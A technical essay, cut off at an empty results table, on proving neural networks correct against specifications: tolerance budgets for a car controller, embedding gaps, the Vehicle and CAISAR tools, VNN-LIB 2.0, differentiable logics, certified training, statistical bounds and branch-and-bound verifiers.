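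The network's tolerance is the margin left over by the rest of the system. The road allows 3, the wind uses 1 and the sensor error uses 0.75, so the tolerance is 1.25. If the sensor error could be as large as σ, the tolerance would be 2 − 3σ. A sensor error of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.5, and with an error above two thirds even the exact law could leave the road. An engineer who cannot train an accurate enough network can therefore buy a better sensor.

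Daggitt and colleagues proved the second half of this argument in four proof assistants, and the guarantee holds for any number of time steps. They contrast it with tools that analyse the network and environment together, which need less human work but can rarely handle more than a few hundred time steps. However, the proof applies to a real car only if the car behaves as modelled. If the car goes from 3 to −3 in a single step, which the assumptions allow, the law requires sideways velocity to change by 9 units at once, and a real car might be unable to do that. The 2025 paper calls the example a toy.

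Other requirements lead to a property with no reference function. In an example from Komendantskaya, a car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the gap between them must never close. If the car behind is v faster and can brake at a rate B, it needs a distance of v²/2B to match the speed of the car in front. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The property is that the network brakes at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is larger than this distance. This sets only a minimum braking rate, so many different controllers satisfy it.

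The second case study in the 2026 paper is more realistic. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from the drug's present concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. This depends on every earlier dose, whereas a network verifier usually examines one run of the network. Daggitt and colleagues deal with this by assuming that doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the next one. After that the older doses can only decline, so it is enough that

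concentration now + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

They trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and checked it against this property with Marabou, a network verifier. About 1,200 lines of Rocq then prove that the property rules out an overdose at any time. A network that never gave any drug would also satisfy the property, so showing that the patient recovers needs a separate specification or other evidence.

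### What is lost when equality becomes tolerance

Errors add up along a chain of approximate stages, as they would across compiler passes, and each stage can also magnify the errors it receives. A function has Lipschitz constant L if it never magnifies the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. Suppose a chain of stages each has Lipschitz constant L, and a network replaces each one with an error of at most ε. If the error after k stages is at most E(k), the next stage can multiply it by L and then add its own:

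E(k + 1) = L·E(k) + ε.

With L = 1, ten stages accumulate an error of at most 10ε. With L = 2, the bound grows from ε to 3ε, 7ε and 15ε, and reaches 1,023ε after the tenth stage. A chain reaches this worst case if each stage doubles its input and adds an error of ε in the same direction. With L = ½, the total never reaches 2ε, because each stage halves the errors it receives. An engineer who wants a final error below 0.1 from ten stages can therefore allow each stage an error of about 0.05 if L = ½, 0.01 if L = 1, or 0.0001 if L = 2. L is a property of the task and has little to do with how well anyone trains the networks.

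A single constant error bound is often too crude. Westbrook and Chaudhuri (2013), in *A Semantics for Approximate Program Transformations*, consider a compiler that saves time by replacing sin(x) with x. The error is about 0.00017 at x = 0.1 and about 0.16 at x = 1. If the program then takes the reciprocal of the result, the error at 0.1 grows a hundredfold, to about 0.017. They conclude that the error of a transformed function must itself be a function, which takes the input and its existing error and returns the output error. For the sine example, if a positive input x already has an error q, the output error is at most q + x − sin(x).

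With errors in this form, part of the compiler proof still applies. According to Westbrook and Chaudhuri, people previously had to prove an error bound separately for each transformed program and prove it again whenever the program changed. In their system, the designer of a transformation proves its error function correct once. The compiler then combines the error functions into one expression for the whole program, which still has to be shown to stay below the limit. They apply this to a compiler that replaces real numbers with floating-point ones and can also skip some iterations of a loop. But the designer has to know the error function. For the sine it is a short formula, whereas a trained network has no rule from which to derive it, and the best available is normally a bound that a verifier has proved over a region.

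A controller in a feedback loop is a chain of this kind with no last stage, because each output affects the next input. Errors don't accumulate in the car example because the control law cancels the displacement and drift caused by earlier deviations, so the latest deviation d is the only one that affects the car's next position. If the law corrected only part of the drift at each step, old errors would linger and 1.25 would be too loose a tolerance.

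Not every stable system is as forgiving when the controller is a network that learns by copying an expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. It proves that in some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic controller learned from demonstrations alone does far worse in operation than on the expert's own data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the proof, the learner receives demonstrations that fit two different systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other, so a controller that imitates the demonstrations closely enough will destabilise one of the two.

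In their experiment on such a system, the errors of ordinary imitation compounded badly. Controllers that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better. Applying no control gave larger errors at first, but these did not grow, and it eventually did better than every learned controller.

The theorem does not apply to the car, for two reasons. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, while the proof for the car uses the update rules. They also measure training error on the states that the expert visits, while ψ limits the deviation at every pair of readings in a region that the car never leaves. They also show that plain imitation works well if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough. However, a small average error on demonstrations cannot replace a tolerance that holds throughout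 a region, even if the two numbers are similar.

### When the output is a choice

Many networks return a score for each of several options, and the software acts on the best one. A small error in the scores can then cause a large error in behaviour. Suppose the reference function for steering an aircraft gives 0.52 to "turn left" and 0.48 to "turn right", and the tolerance is 0.03. A network that returns 0.49 and 0.51 is within tolerance on both scores, but the aircraft turns right instead of left.

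Approximation error can't change the choice if the best score leads all the others by more than 2ε, since the best score can fall by at most ε and a rival can rise by at most ε. A specification for a choice therefore needs a margin as well as a tolerance. It can require the network to agree with the reference when the lead exceeds 2ε and allow either option otherwise. The proof about the surrounding system must then cover both options in the close cases. This may be difficult for collision avoidance, because an aircraft that alternates between left and right may be worse off than one that keeps to one direction.

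*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) applies a similar idea to comparing two networks. Its property, δ-Top-1 equivalence, requires the second network to choose the same option as the first wherever the first has a confidence above δ, so a lower δ gives a stronger guarantee. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, analyses the two networks together and always matched or improved on the δ that a leading general-purpose verifier could prove. That verifier obtained guarantees for only 10 of the benchmark networks. For three of these, neither tool could do better than δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which guarantees agreement only where the first network is more than 99.99999% confident. If it is never that confident, the guarantee covers no inputs. Anyone who relies on a margin should therefore also check how often the network's inputs fall inside it.

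### The embedding gap

The property ψ for the car is about metres, but the network never receives metres. Networks train better when their inputs lie in a small standard range, so the software around this one first converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8, which maps the interval from −4 to 4 onto the interval from 0 to 1. A reading of −3.25 becomes 0.09375 and a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. If z0 and z1 are the converted readings and y is the network's output, then x0 = 8·z0 − 4 and x1 = 8·z1 − 4, and the condition on the output becomes

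2.75 < y + 16·z0 − 8·z1 < 5.25.

This is what the network verifier has to prove for all z0 and z1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625. It is hard to recognise as a statement about staying on a road. The difference between this version and the one in metres is the embedding gap. Because of this gap, the proof needs a third part, which shows that any network with the property in converted numbers also has the property ψ in metres once the conversion is in place.

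A mistake here can make the controller's output wrong even when the verifier's result about the network is correct. Suppose the verifier's query assumes (x + 4)/8, but a programmer writes (x + 5)/10 in the car's software. The network then receives every reading as if it were 0.8 times its true value. Even a network that reproduced the control law perfectly would return 0.8·(x1 − 2·x0). When the readings are 3.25 and −3.25, that is off by 1.95, which exceeds the tolerance of 1.25.

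Some real-world quantities have no natural counterpart among the network's numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the software encodes as 0 or 1. A query can state that the input is exactly 0 or exactly 1, but verification needs much more computation for each such condition, so most people let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof then still holds for 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may be meaningless, because no actual input has that value.

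Vehicle, the language the 2025 paper is named after, lets the engineer write the specification in real units and include the conversion in it. The car's specification takes about 20 lines. The compiler turns them into queries for Marabou, a statement for a proof assistant, and a loss function for training. Before Vehicle, engineers had to write the property separately for each tool and check by eye that the versions agreed.

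Producing the queries requires some algebra. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives a small example in which a specification uses two quantities, a0 and a1, and the network receives their sum x0 = a0 + a1 and their difference x1 = a0 − a1. The verifier's language has variables only for the network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler has to solve for a0 and a1, which gives a0 = (x0 + x1)/2 and a1 = (x0 − x1)/2. The condition that a0 is positive then becomes (x0 + x1)/2 > 0. The standard method for solving such equations takes time proportional to the cube of their number, which is already a problem for a small image with 784 pixels. On representative specifications, the time the paper's compiler needs grows linearly with the number of inputs.

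The method works only if the compiler can invert the conversion, so with a solver for linear equations it can handle only linear conversions. It also cannot handle specifications that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", as in "for every position there is a speed at which the controller brakes", because the verifiers search only for a single counterexample.

The proof assistant receives ψ as an assumption about a function whose weights it does not have. To tie the assumption to the right network, Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network's file. If somebody retrains the network without verifying it again, the Agda proof stops working. The links to Agda and Rocq have this protection, but those to Isabelle and Imandra do not yet. People also have to trust Vehicle itself. Daggitt and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that its translation into verifier queries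 is sound, but no such proof for its export to proof assistants.

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, CAISAR, that also accepts specifications in real units but adds the conversion to the network as extra layers. The verifier therefore receives a larger network that takes real-world inputs. For example, one ACAS Xu property concerns a distant, slow intruder and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. The network's raw output is on a different scale, where that limit is about 3.99. With the conversion inside the network, the engineer can write 1,500.

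The extra layers make verification harder. Alberti and colleagues ran ten ACAS Xu properties in both forms. The verifier PyRAT settled six in the usual form but only two in the extended form, and ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answers in both forms except where it crashed. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three extended properties that the original networks satisfy. Alberti and colleagues reported an inconsistency between the two versions of Marabou to its developers. CAISAR can expose disagreements like this because it can send one specification to many verifiers, but someone still has to find out which verifier is right.

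### A common language for queries

Most verifiers accept queries in VNN-LIB, the language used in the field's annual competition. Its first version was a poor basis for proof. It had no formal syntax, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. For someone coming from compiler verification, its worst fault was that it had no formal semantics, so no one could prove that a tool wrote or read queries correctly.

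*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing definitions. A query now declares each network, with the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs, and lists conditions on them. It is precisely defined as the question of whether any inputs make all the conditions hold at once. To prove ψ for the car, an engineer asks whether any readings in the permitted range lead to an output outside the tolerance. If the verifier proves that none do, ψ holds. Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in Agda, so the developers of a compiler such as Vehicle have a formal definition to prove it correct against.

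The meaning of a query also depends on what the network's file means, and the usual file format, ONNX, has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any such format must provide, including its number types and the function that each model computes. They define the query language, VNN-LIB, in terms of that list, so its definition can stay the same when the format changes.

The new version also allows several networks in one query. This matters for any property that compares two runs, such as the requirement that the car steers further left when it is further to the right. The engineer declares the network twice and marks the second copy as equal to the first. The engineer can also declare two networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a network before and after retraining, and check whether their outputs ever differ by more than a tolerance. With the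 first version, people had to merge the networks into one file, so the file they verified was not one they would run.

Verifiers cannot always answer such a question, even when it can be stated. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to check whether two small networks with five inputs ever differ by more than 0.125 in their first output. Every verifier they tried ran out of time on this check, which is the network counterpart of translation validation.

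The number types address another ambiguity, since a query can now state whether it concerns rounded or exact arithmetic. To avoid excluding the many verifiers that ignore rounding, Roy and colleagues added a type called "real". By using it, the author of a query explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

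## Whether the training procedure can be proved correct

The most ambitious way to carry over a compiler proof would be to prove the training procedure correct once, so that every network it later produced came with a guarantee. The theorem would read

for every specification ψ and every network N: if train(ψ) = N, then ψ(N).

Like CompCert, the trainer could report failure instead of returning a network, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on the trainer's criterion for success. An ordinary trainer stops when the loss is low enough, but a low loss does not imply ψ.

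### What a low loss leaves open

A network can have a low average error in training and still exceed its tolerance on some inputs. The car controller's control law is x1 − 2·x0, with a tolerance of 1.25. If training minimises the average squared deviation from the law over 10,000 pairs of readings and brings it down to 0.001, the squared deviations add up to 10. A single pair could account for all of that, and the network would then be off by about 3.2 on that pair. An engineer can catch this by checking the largest deviation instead of the average, but inputs outside the training set are harder to deal with.

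Suppose the training set contains every pair of readings from −3.25 to 3.25 in steps of 0.1, which makes 4,356 pairs, and a network matches the law exactly on all of them. Now add three units whose combined output is

40·max(0, x0 − 0.95) − 80·max(0, x0 − 1) + 40·max(0, x0 − 1.05).

This is a spike that reaches a height of 2 at x0 = 1. It is 0 except when x0 is between 0.95 and 1.05, where there are no training examples, so the enlarged network still has a loss of exactly 0. But when the sensor reads 1, the correction is wrong by 2, and the car may leave the road. Gradient descent might never produce such a spike, but a theorem that relied on the loss alone could not rule it out, because the loss is the same with and without it.

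The theorem is true for a much simpler trainer, one that can only choose the numbers a, b and c in a·x0 + b·x1 + c. Three pairs of readings that do not lie on one line determine all three numbers, so a loss of 0 on those pairs means the result equals the control law everywhere, whichever linear law the engineer specified. This no longer works with ReLU units, because many different networks fit the same examples.

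Knowing how steep the network is would also help. Suppose someone had shown that the deviation changes by at most 10 times the larger change in the two readings. Every permitted pair is within 0.05 of a training pair in each reading, so a loss of 0 would limit the deviation to 0.5 everywhere. The spike would violate this condition because its slope is 40. But the slope depends on the weights, so someone has to establish it for each network after training.

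Even a proof that training reaches its goal would not be enough to show that the model meets its specification. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a machine-checked convergence proof for the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network. If some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, perceptron training finds such weights in finitely many steps, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they classify other examples correctly.

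### Correct gradients

Researchers have proved that a training program computes its gradients correctly. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) explain in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* that this is worth proving because people may not suspect a programming error when training stalls, since noisy data or a poor choice of model can also make it stall.

Their system, Certigrad, handles calculations that include random choices. The loss is then an average over those choices, and each run of the program yields only an estimate of its gradient. The theorem, which they proved in the proof assistant Lean, says

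for every calculation g and parameters θ that meet certain conditions: average of the program's estimates = gradient of the average loss.

Individual estimates may be off, but they have no systematic error. The proof's conditions are mostly mathematical. For example, the gradients and averages in the formula must exist. Selsam and colleagues discovered some of these conditions only when the proof failed without them.

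Attempting such a proof can expose a mistake. Suppose a programmer enters the derivative of log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU, as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim that this is correct to the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false except at x = 0. The right-hand side is the correct derivative.

This is the closest that work on training has come to the form of a compiler proof, because one theorem covers every calculation that meets the conditions, including those nobody has written yet. On a network for handwritten digits, the loss fell at the same rate as with TensorFlow, a standard machine learning library, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the running program uses floating-point numbers and an unproved library for matrix operations.

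However, the "source" in this theorem is a loss function, not ψ. The network with the spike has a loss of 0, so the correct gradient is also 0, and a trainer with perfect gradients would leave the spike in place.

### Bounds on the failure rate

A statistical guarantee limits how often the network fails, rather than covering every input. Suppose the network fails with probability p on an input drawn at random from some distribution, and an engineer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would make that result less than 5% likely, so if all n tests succeed, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

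3,000 tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.1%. Bounding it at 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion inputs, takes about 3 billion such tests. A car taking ten readings a second would have to drive continuously for nine and a half years to collect that many, and consecutive readings are not independent.

When some tests fail, the engineer needs a more general bound. The standard one, given in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the error rate measured on n test inputs and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 40,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points.

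Both bounds require test inputs that played no part in training. If the engineer measures accuracy on the training examples, the bound has to allow for the possibility that the trainer picked a network that happens to suit those examples. Bagnall and Stewart, in *Certifying the True Error*, present a system called MLCert, which contains machine-checked proofs of bounds for both situations. With m independent examples, they have the form

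probability that true accuracy < measured accuracy − ε is at most K·e^(−2ε²m).

K is 1 for a separate test set and, for the training set, the number of different networks that the trainer could have returned. The proof does not depend on how the trainer chooses among them, so it applies to networks trained in TensorFlow. It would also apply to a trainer that computed the wrong gradients. Its networks would have low accuracy, and the bound on that accuracy would still be correct.

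Bagnall and Stewart applied this to a handwritten-digit recognition network with ten hidden units, using 240,000 training and 40,000 test examples. Each guarantee below holds with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| Precision of the weights | Accuracy on training examples | Guaranteed from training examples | Guaranteed from test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

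The more precise network is more accurate, but its guarantee from the training examples is worse because K rises from 2^15,944 to 2^127,104. For a network with ten times as many 16-bit weights, the formula gives an ε of about 1.35, so it guarantees only that the accuracy is above a negative number, which researchers call a vacuous bound. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), bounds for deep learning models are typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to certain kinds of model. The paper instead bounds the error of a simpler substitute model and then bounds how often it disagrees with the original model.

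These results are PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) finds that the strongest usable ones for deep networks have mostly come from two techniques. Compression means finding a shorter description of the network, which in effect reduces K. PAC-Bayes methods usually bound the average error of networks drawn at random from around the trained one. Machine-checked proofs are starting to cover this theory. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that replaces the count K with a measure of how well the available functions can fit random labels.

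All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Readings collected on calm days give no bound for a storm. The controller's output also affects the next reading, so readings collected while another controller was steering come from a different distribution.

An attacker does not draw inputs from any such distribution. The spike in the example breaks the tolerance for about 0.6% of readings, so 500 tests spread evenly over the range would probably find it. If the spike were a thousand times narrower, finding it would take about 500,000 tests, but an attacker who could read the weights would need only one input, x0 = 1. If the trainer is not trusted, theory shows that a network can contain hidden behaviour that escapes testing.

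### Turning the specification into a loss

Training can also use the specification directly. A differentiable logic translates a formula into a loss that measures how far a network is from satisfying it. If d is the deviation from the control law, the condition d < 1.25 can become the loss d − 1.25, which is negative when the condition holds and positive when d exceeds 1.25. Similarly, the condition −d < 1.25 becomes −d − 1.25. The "and" that joins the two conditions is harder to translate.

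One option is to take the larger of the two losses. This is sound because the larger loss is negative only if both conditions hold. But if the losses are 0.8 and 0.7, reducing the second to 0.1 leaves the larger at 0.8, so the gradient doesn't reflect the second condition at all. Adding the losses avoids this problem but is unsound, because losses of −3 and 1 sum to −2, which is negative even though one condition fails. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) calls the property that improving any one part improves the whole "shadow-lifting", and points out that every logic that defines "and" by a minimum or maximum lacks it.

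DL2, one of the first such logics designed for machine learning, counts only violations, so a condition that holds adds 0 to the loss, whatever its margin. The total loss is 0 exactly when the formula holds. This is a soundness theorem, but Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, consider it of little use because in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0. By the theorem, a loss of 0.001 and a loss of 100 both mean only that the formula fails.

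No clever choice of "and" removes the conflict entirely. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation can have three desirable properties at once. Write a ∧ b for the combined loss. Logic suggests that a ∧ a = a, since repeating a condition adds nothing, and that grouping should not matter. Training requires that a ∧ b strictly increase with both a and b. Now let c = a ∧ b. Then

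a ∧ c = a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b = c.

But c ∧ c is also c. Since the operation is strictly increasing, a and c can give the same result only if a = c. The same argument from the other side gives b = c, so a = b. The three properties are therefore compatible only if all losses are equal.

Flinkow and colleagues give up the first property. Their logic, QLL, uses

a ∧ b = (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

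a smooth function that approaches the larger of a and b as p grows. With p = 5, two losses of −0.1 combine to about 0.04, so the formula appears to fail although both conditions hold. This error is on the safe side. The corresponding "or" errs in the other direction, since two losses of 0.1 combine to −0.04 although both conditions fail. Flinkow and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 0 exactly when the formula holds, but only in the limit where "and" and "or" are the maximum and minimum again. They acknowledge that they have no proved bound linking the loss in practice to whether the specification holds.

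In one experiment, a network classified pictures of clothes, and the constraint was that no small change to a picture should make the network confuse clothing with footwear. After training with DL2, a search found no counterexamples for 99.8% of the test pictures. On a random sample of them, the verifier Marabou proved the constraint for only 31.0% and ran out of time on another 36.6%. With QLL, the search result was similar, at 99.0%, but Marabou proved the constraint for 87.2%. On a robustness constraint for handwritten digits, after training with a logic built on minimum and maximum, the search found no counterexamples in 94.7% of cases, but Marabou proved none.

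A better logic can therefore produce networks that satisfy the specification far more often, with slightly lower accuracy. On the clothing task, accuracy was 85.2% with QLL and 87.4% without any constraint. But it was not possible to tell from a low loss which networks satisfied the specification.

A "for every" in a specification causes a further problem. During training, a search looks for the input that violates the formula most, and the trainer adjusts the weights on that input. If the search misses the worst input, the loss does not account for it. Capucci and colleagues prove a theorem connecting the value of the loss to a degree of truth, but it covers only formulas without "for every", so it does not apply to ψ for the car.

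### Training on a provable bound

Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that covers every input in a region. The usual method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. For example, Bollig's hand-made network for the maximum adds max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂), and subtracts max(0, −x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first two units also lie between 0 and 1, and the third is 0, so the calculation bounds the output between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but loose. The true range is 0 to 1, because the first unit reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1.

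The trainer then minimises the loss at the worst value that the bound allows. Unlike with the other losses, success on a region amounts to a proof for that region, apart from rounding. The car's permitted readings form a square, which an engineer could divide into small boxes. If the bound on the deviation stayed below 1.25 in every box, ψ would hold. Training may still fail, because it has to find weights that are correct and also simple enough for a crude calculation to confirm that they are correct.

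Nearly all the work in this area concerns the robustness of image classifiers, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that these methods usually have limited support for other specifications. The extra simplicity reduces accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) start with a "teacher" network trained on the worst changes to each image that a search could find. They then train a second network of the same structure to imitate the teacher while keeping its own interval bounds low. The table gives both networks' accuracy on unaltered images, and the share of images for which a verifier proved that no permitted change makes the second network misclassify the image.

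| Images | Largest change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy | Second network's accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The verifier proved the teacher models robust on a share of images close to zero. It failed on each of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified training therefore makes proof possible where it otherwise was not. It lowers accuracy very little on digits, but can lower it by up to twenty percentage points on photographs.

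Better training algorithms may not recover all of the lost accuracy, because requiring robustness can reduce accuracy however the model is trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes data in which many features are each weakly related to the right answer, and a classifier gets high accuracy by averaging them. An adversary can shift all of these features slightly, so a robust classifier has to ignore them and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

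In the most successful methods, a low loss also no longer proves that the property holds for every input in the region. Melis and colleagues explain that training on the full interval bound constrains the network too much, so recent methods mix that bound with the loss on counterexamples found by a search, or compute intervals only for a smaller box around such a counterexample. Researchers accept the lack of proof because a separate verifier examines the network after training. That step is becoming an obstacle too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 60 robustness questions about networks from certified training, some of which a leading verifier could not settle within a substantial time limit.

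### A certified machine learning compiler

Komendantskaya proposes a certified machine learning compiler, which would require a proof that the translation from specification to loss is sound and has the properties that training needs, such as shadow-lifting. The compiler could take specifications written in Vehicle, which Daggitt and colleagues already compile to both a loss and verifier queries. The benefit would be that engineers train for the same property they later verify. Cordeiro and colleagues report that engineers do not always do this today, even for simple robustness properties.

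The proof is unfinished mainly because statements containing "for every" are hard to handle. Among the well-known fuzzy logics, which allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1, Komendantskaya finds only one with a sound and complete extension to such statements, and it relies on minimum and maximum. A newer idea is to interpret "for every" as a kind of average over the inputs that gives extra weight to the worst ones. Proving the properties of this interpretation by machine requires formal theories of probability and integration that the proof libraries do not yet fully provide.

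Even if we had one proof connecting the specification to the loss and another, like Certigrad's, connecting the loss to its gradient, we would still need to prove that a long series of correct gradient steps leads to a network that satisfies ψ. That theorem would have to hold for all, or at least most, random choices of starting weights and orders of the examples. It would also have to deal with specifications that no network of the chosen size can satisfy.

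A trainer could make the original theorem true without solving any of these problems if it treated its networks as CompCert treats register assignments, and returned one only after a proved verifier had established that it satisfies ψ. Then train(ψ) = N would imply ψ(N) even if the trainer guessed the weights at random, but the verifier would have to do all the work of proving ψ(N).

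## Checking each trained network against the specification

A network verifier can check the result of training, much as a translation validator checks the output of a compiler. The engineer gives the verifier the trained weights and the property ψ, and doesn't need to reason about the training data, the loss or the gradients.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that training for the car produced a network with two middle units. Write z for x1 − 2·x0, the correction that the control law prescribes. The network computes

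f = 0.9·ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

The network matches the law exactly for negative z and returns 10% too little for positive z. The engineer needs a proof that, for all readings from −3.25 to 3.25, f − z stays within 1.25, the tolerance left after allowing for the wind and the sensor.

Interval bounds are the simplest method to try. With these readings, z lies between −9.75 and 9.75, so ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) each lie between 0 and 9.75, and f lies between −9.75 and 8.775. Subtracting z puts f − z between −19.5 and 18.525. These bounds are valid but too loose to prove that f − z stays within the tolerance of 1.25, because the calculation treats each occurrence of z as an unrelated number. The difference f − z could equal −19.5 only if z were −9.75 in the network and 9.75 in the control law.

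Splitting on the sign of z removes the problem:

if z ≥ 0, then f − z = 0.9z − z = −0.1z, which lies between −0.975 and 0

if z ≤ 0, then f − z = z − z = 0

Every pair of readings falls under one of these cases, so ψ holds for all of them.

Suppose training had ended with 0.85 instead of 0.9. For positive z the deviation is then −0.15z, which reaches −1.4625 at the counterexample x0 = −3.25, x1 = 3.25. The deviation exceeds 1.25 in magnitude wherever z is above about 8.33, a small triangle in one corner of the square of permitted readings. The triangle covers about 1.2% of the square, so a test of 100 random pairs would miss it about 30% of the time (0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). The case split finds the counterexample immediately because −0.15z is linear in the readings, and a linear function takes its extreme values at corners.

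### Relaxing and splitting

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier therefore proves as much as it can without splitting into cases, which requires tighter bounds than intervals give.

A linear relaxation encloses each unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

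α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the car's network, the upper line for ReLU(z) is 0.5z + 4.875. Because the lines keep z as a variable, it cancels when the verifier subtracts the control law. With the best slopes, f − z lies between −4.875 and 4.3875. This is a quarter of the width that intervals gave, though still too wide for the tolerance.

Setting α = 0 for ReLU(−z) would loosen the upper bound from 4.3875 to 9.75. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which took first place in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tunes its slopes by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks. Users don't have to trust that search, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

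If the bounds don't settle the question, the verifier looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each half. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier has proved every part, found a counterexample, or run out of time. For the car, a single split on the sign of z is enough.

The verifier can also split the range of the inputs. If it cuts each of the car's two readings into 64 slices, it can prove ψ in all 4,096 boxes using plain intervals. With the same number of slices per input, a network with five inputs would need over a billion boxes, and the method is infeasible for an image with hundreds of pixels. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs for small networks and units for larger ones.

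A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as in the car example. Branch and bound over the signs of the units is complete for ReLU networks, because fixing the sign of every unit leaves a linear problem, which standard methods solve exactly. A tool that samples inputs can find counterexamples but cannot soundly report a proof. One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, reported proofs based on sampling. Its developer described those answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and the organisers counted two of its answers as wrong.

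### How hard the problem can get

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT problems, and the competition includes a benchmark built on such encodings. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds.

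The network has one input for each variable in the puzzle, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 if the clause above is false and 0 for every other assignment of 0s and 1s, so the sum of such units over all clauses counts the false ones. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, and the network sums these differences over all variables. An input that makes both sums 0 solves the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly settle every query about such networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

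This is a worst-case statement, and four tools still solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. ReLU networks are also easier to verify in principle than ordinary programs, because they have only finitely many sign patterns, which a verifier could check one by one given enough time. Recurrent networks lack this advantage because they read inputs of any length, and Bollig includes an undecidability result for them.

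Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, are at least as hard to verify as ReLU networks in the worst case, since setting the attention weights to zero leaves an ordinary stack of layers. Attention also multiplies values that depend on the input and takes exponentials of the results, so the network is not linear even after the signs of the ReLU units are fixed. The argument that checking the network reduces to solving finitely many linear problems therefore no longer works. The transformers that verifiers handle in practice are tiny. Those in the competition have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one.

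### What current verifiers settle

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
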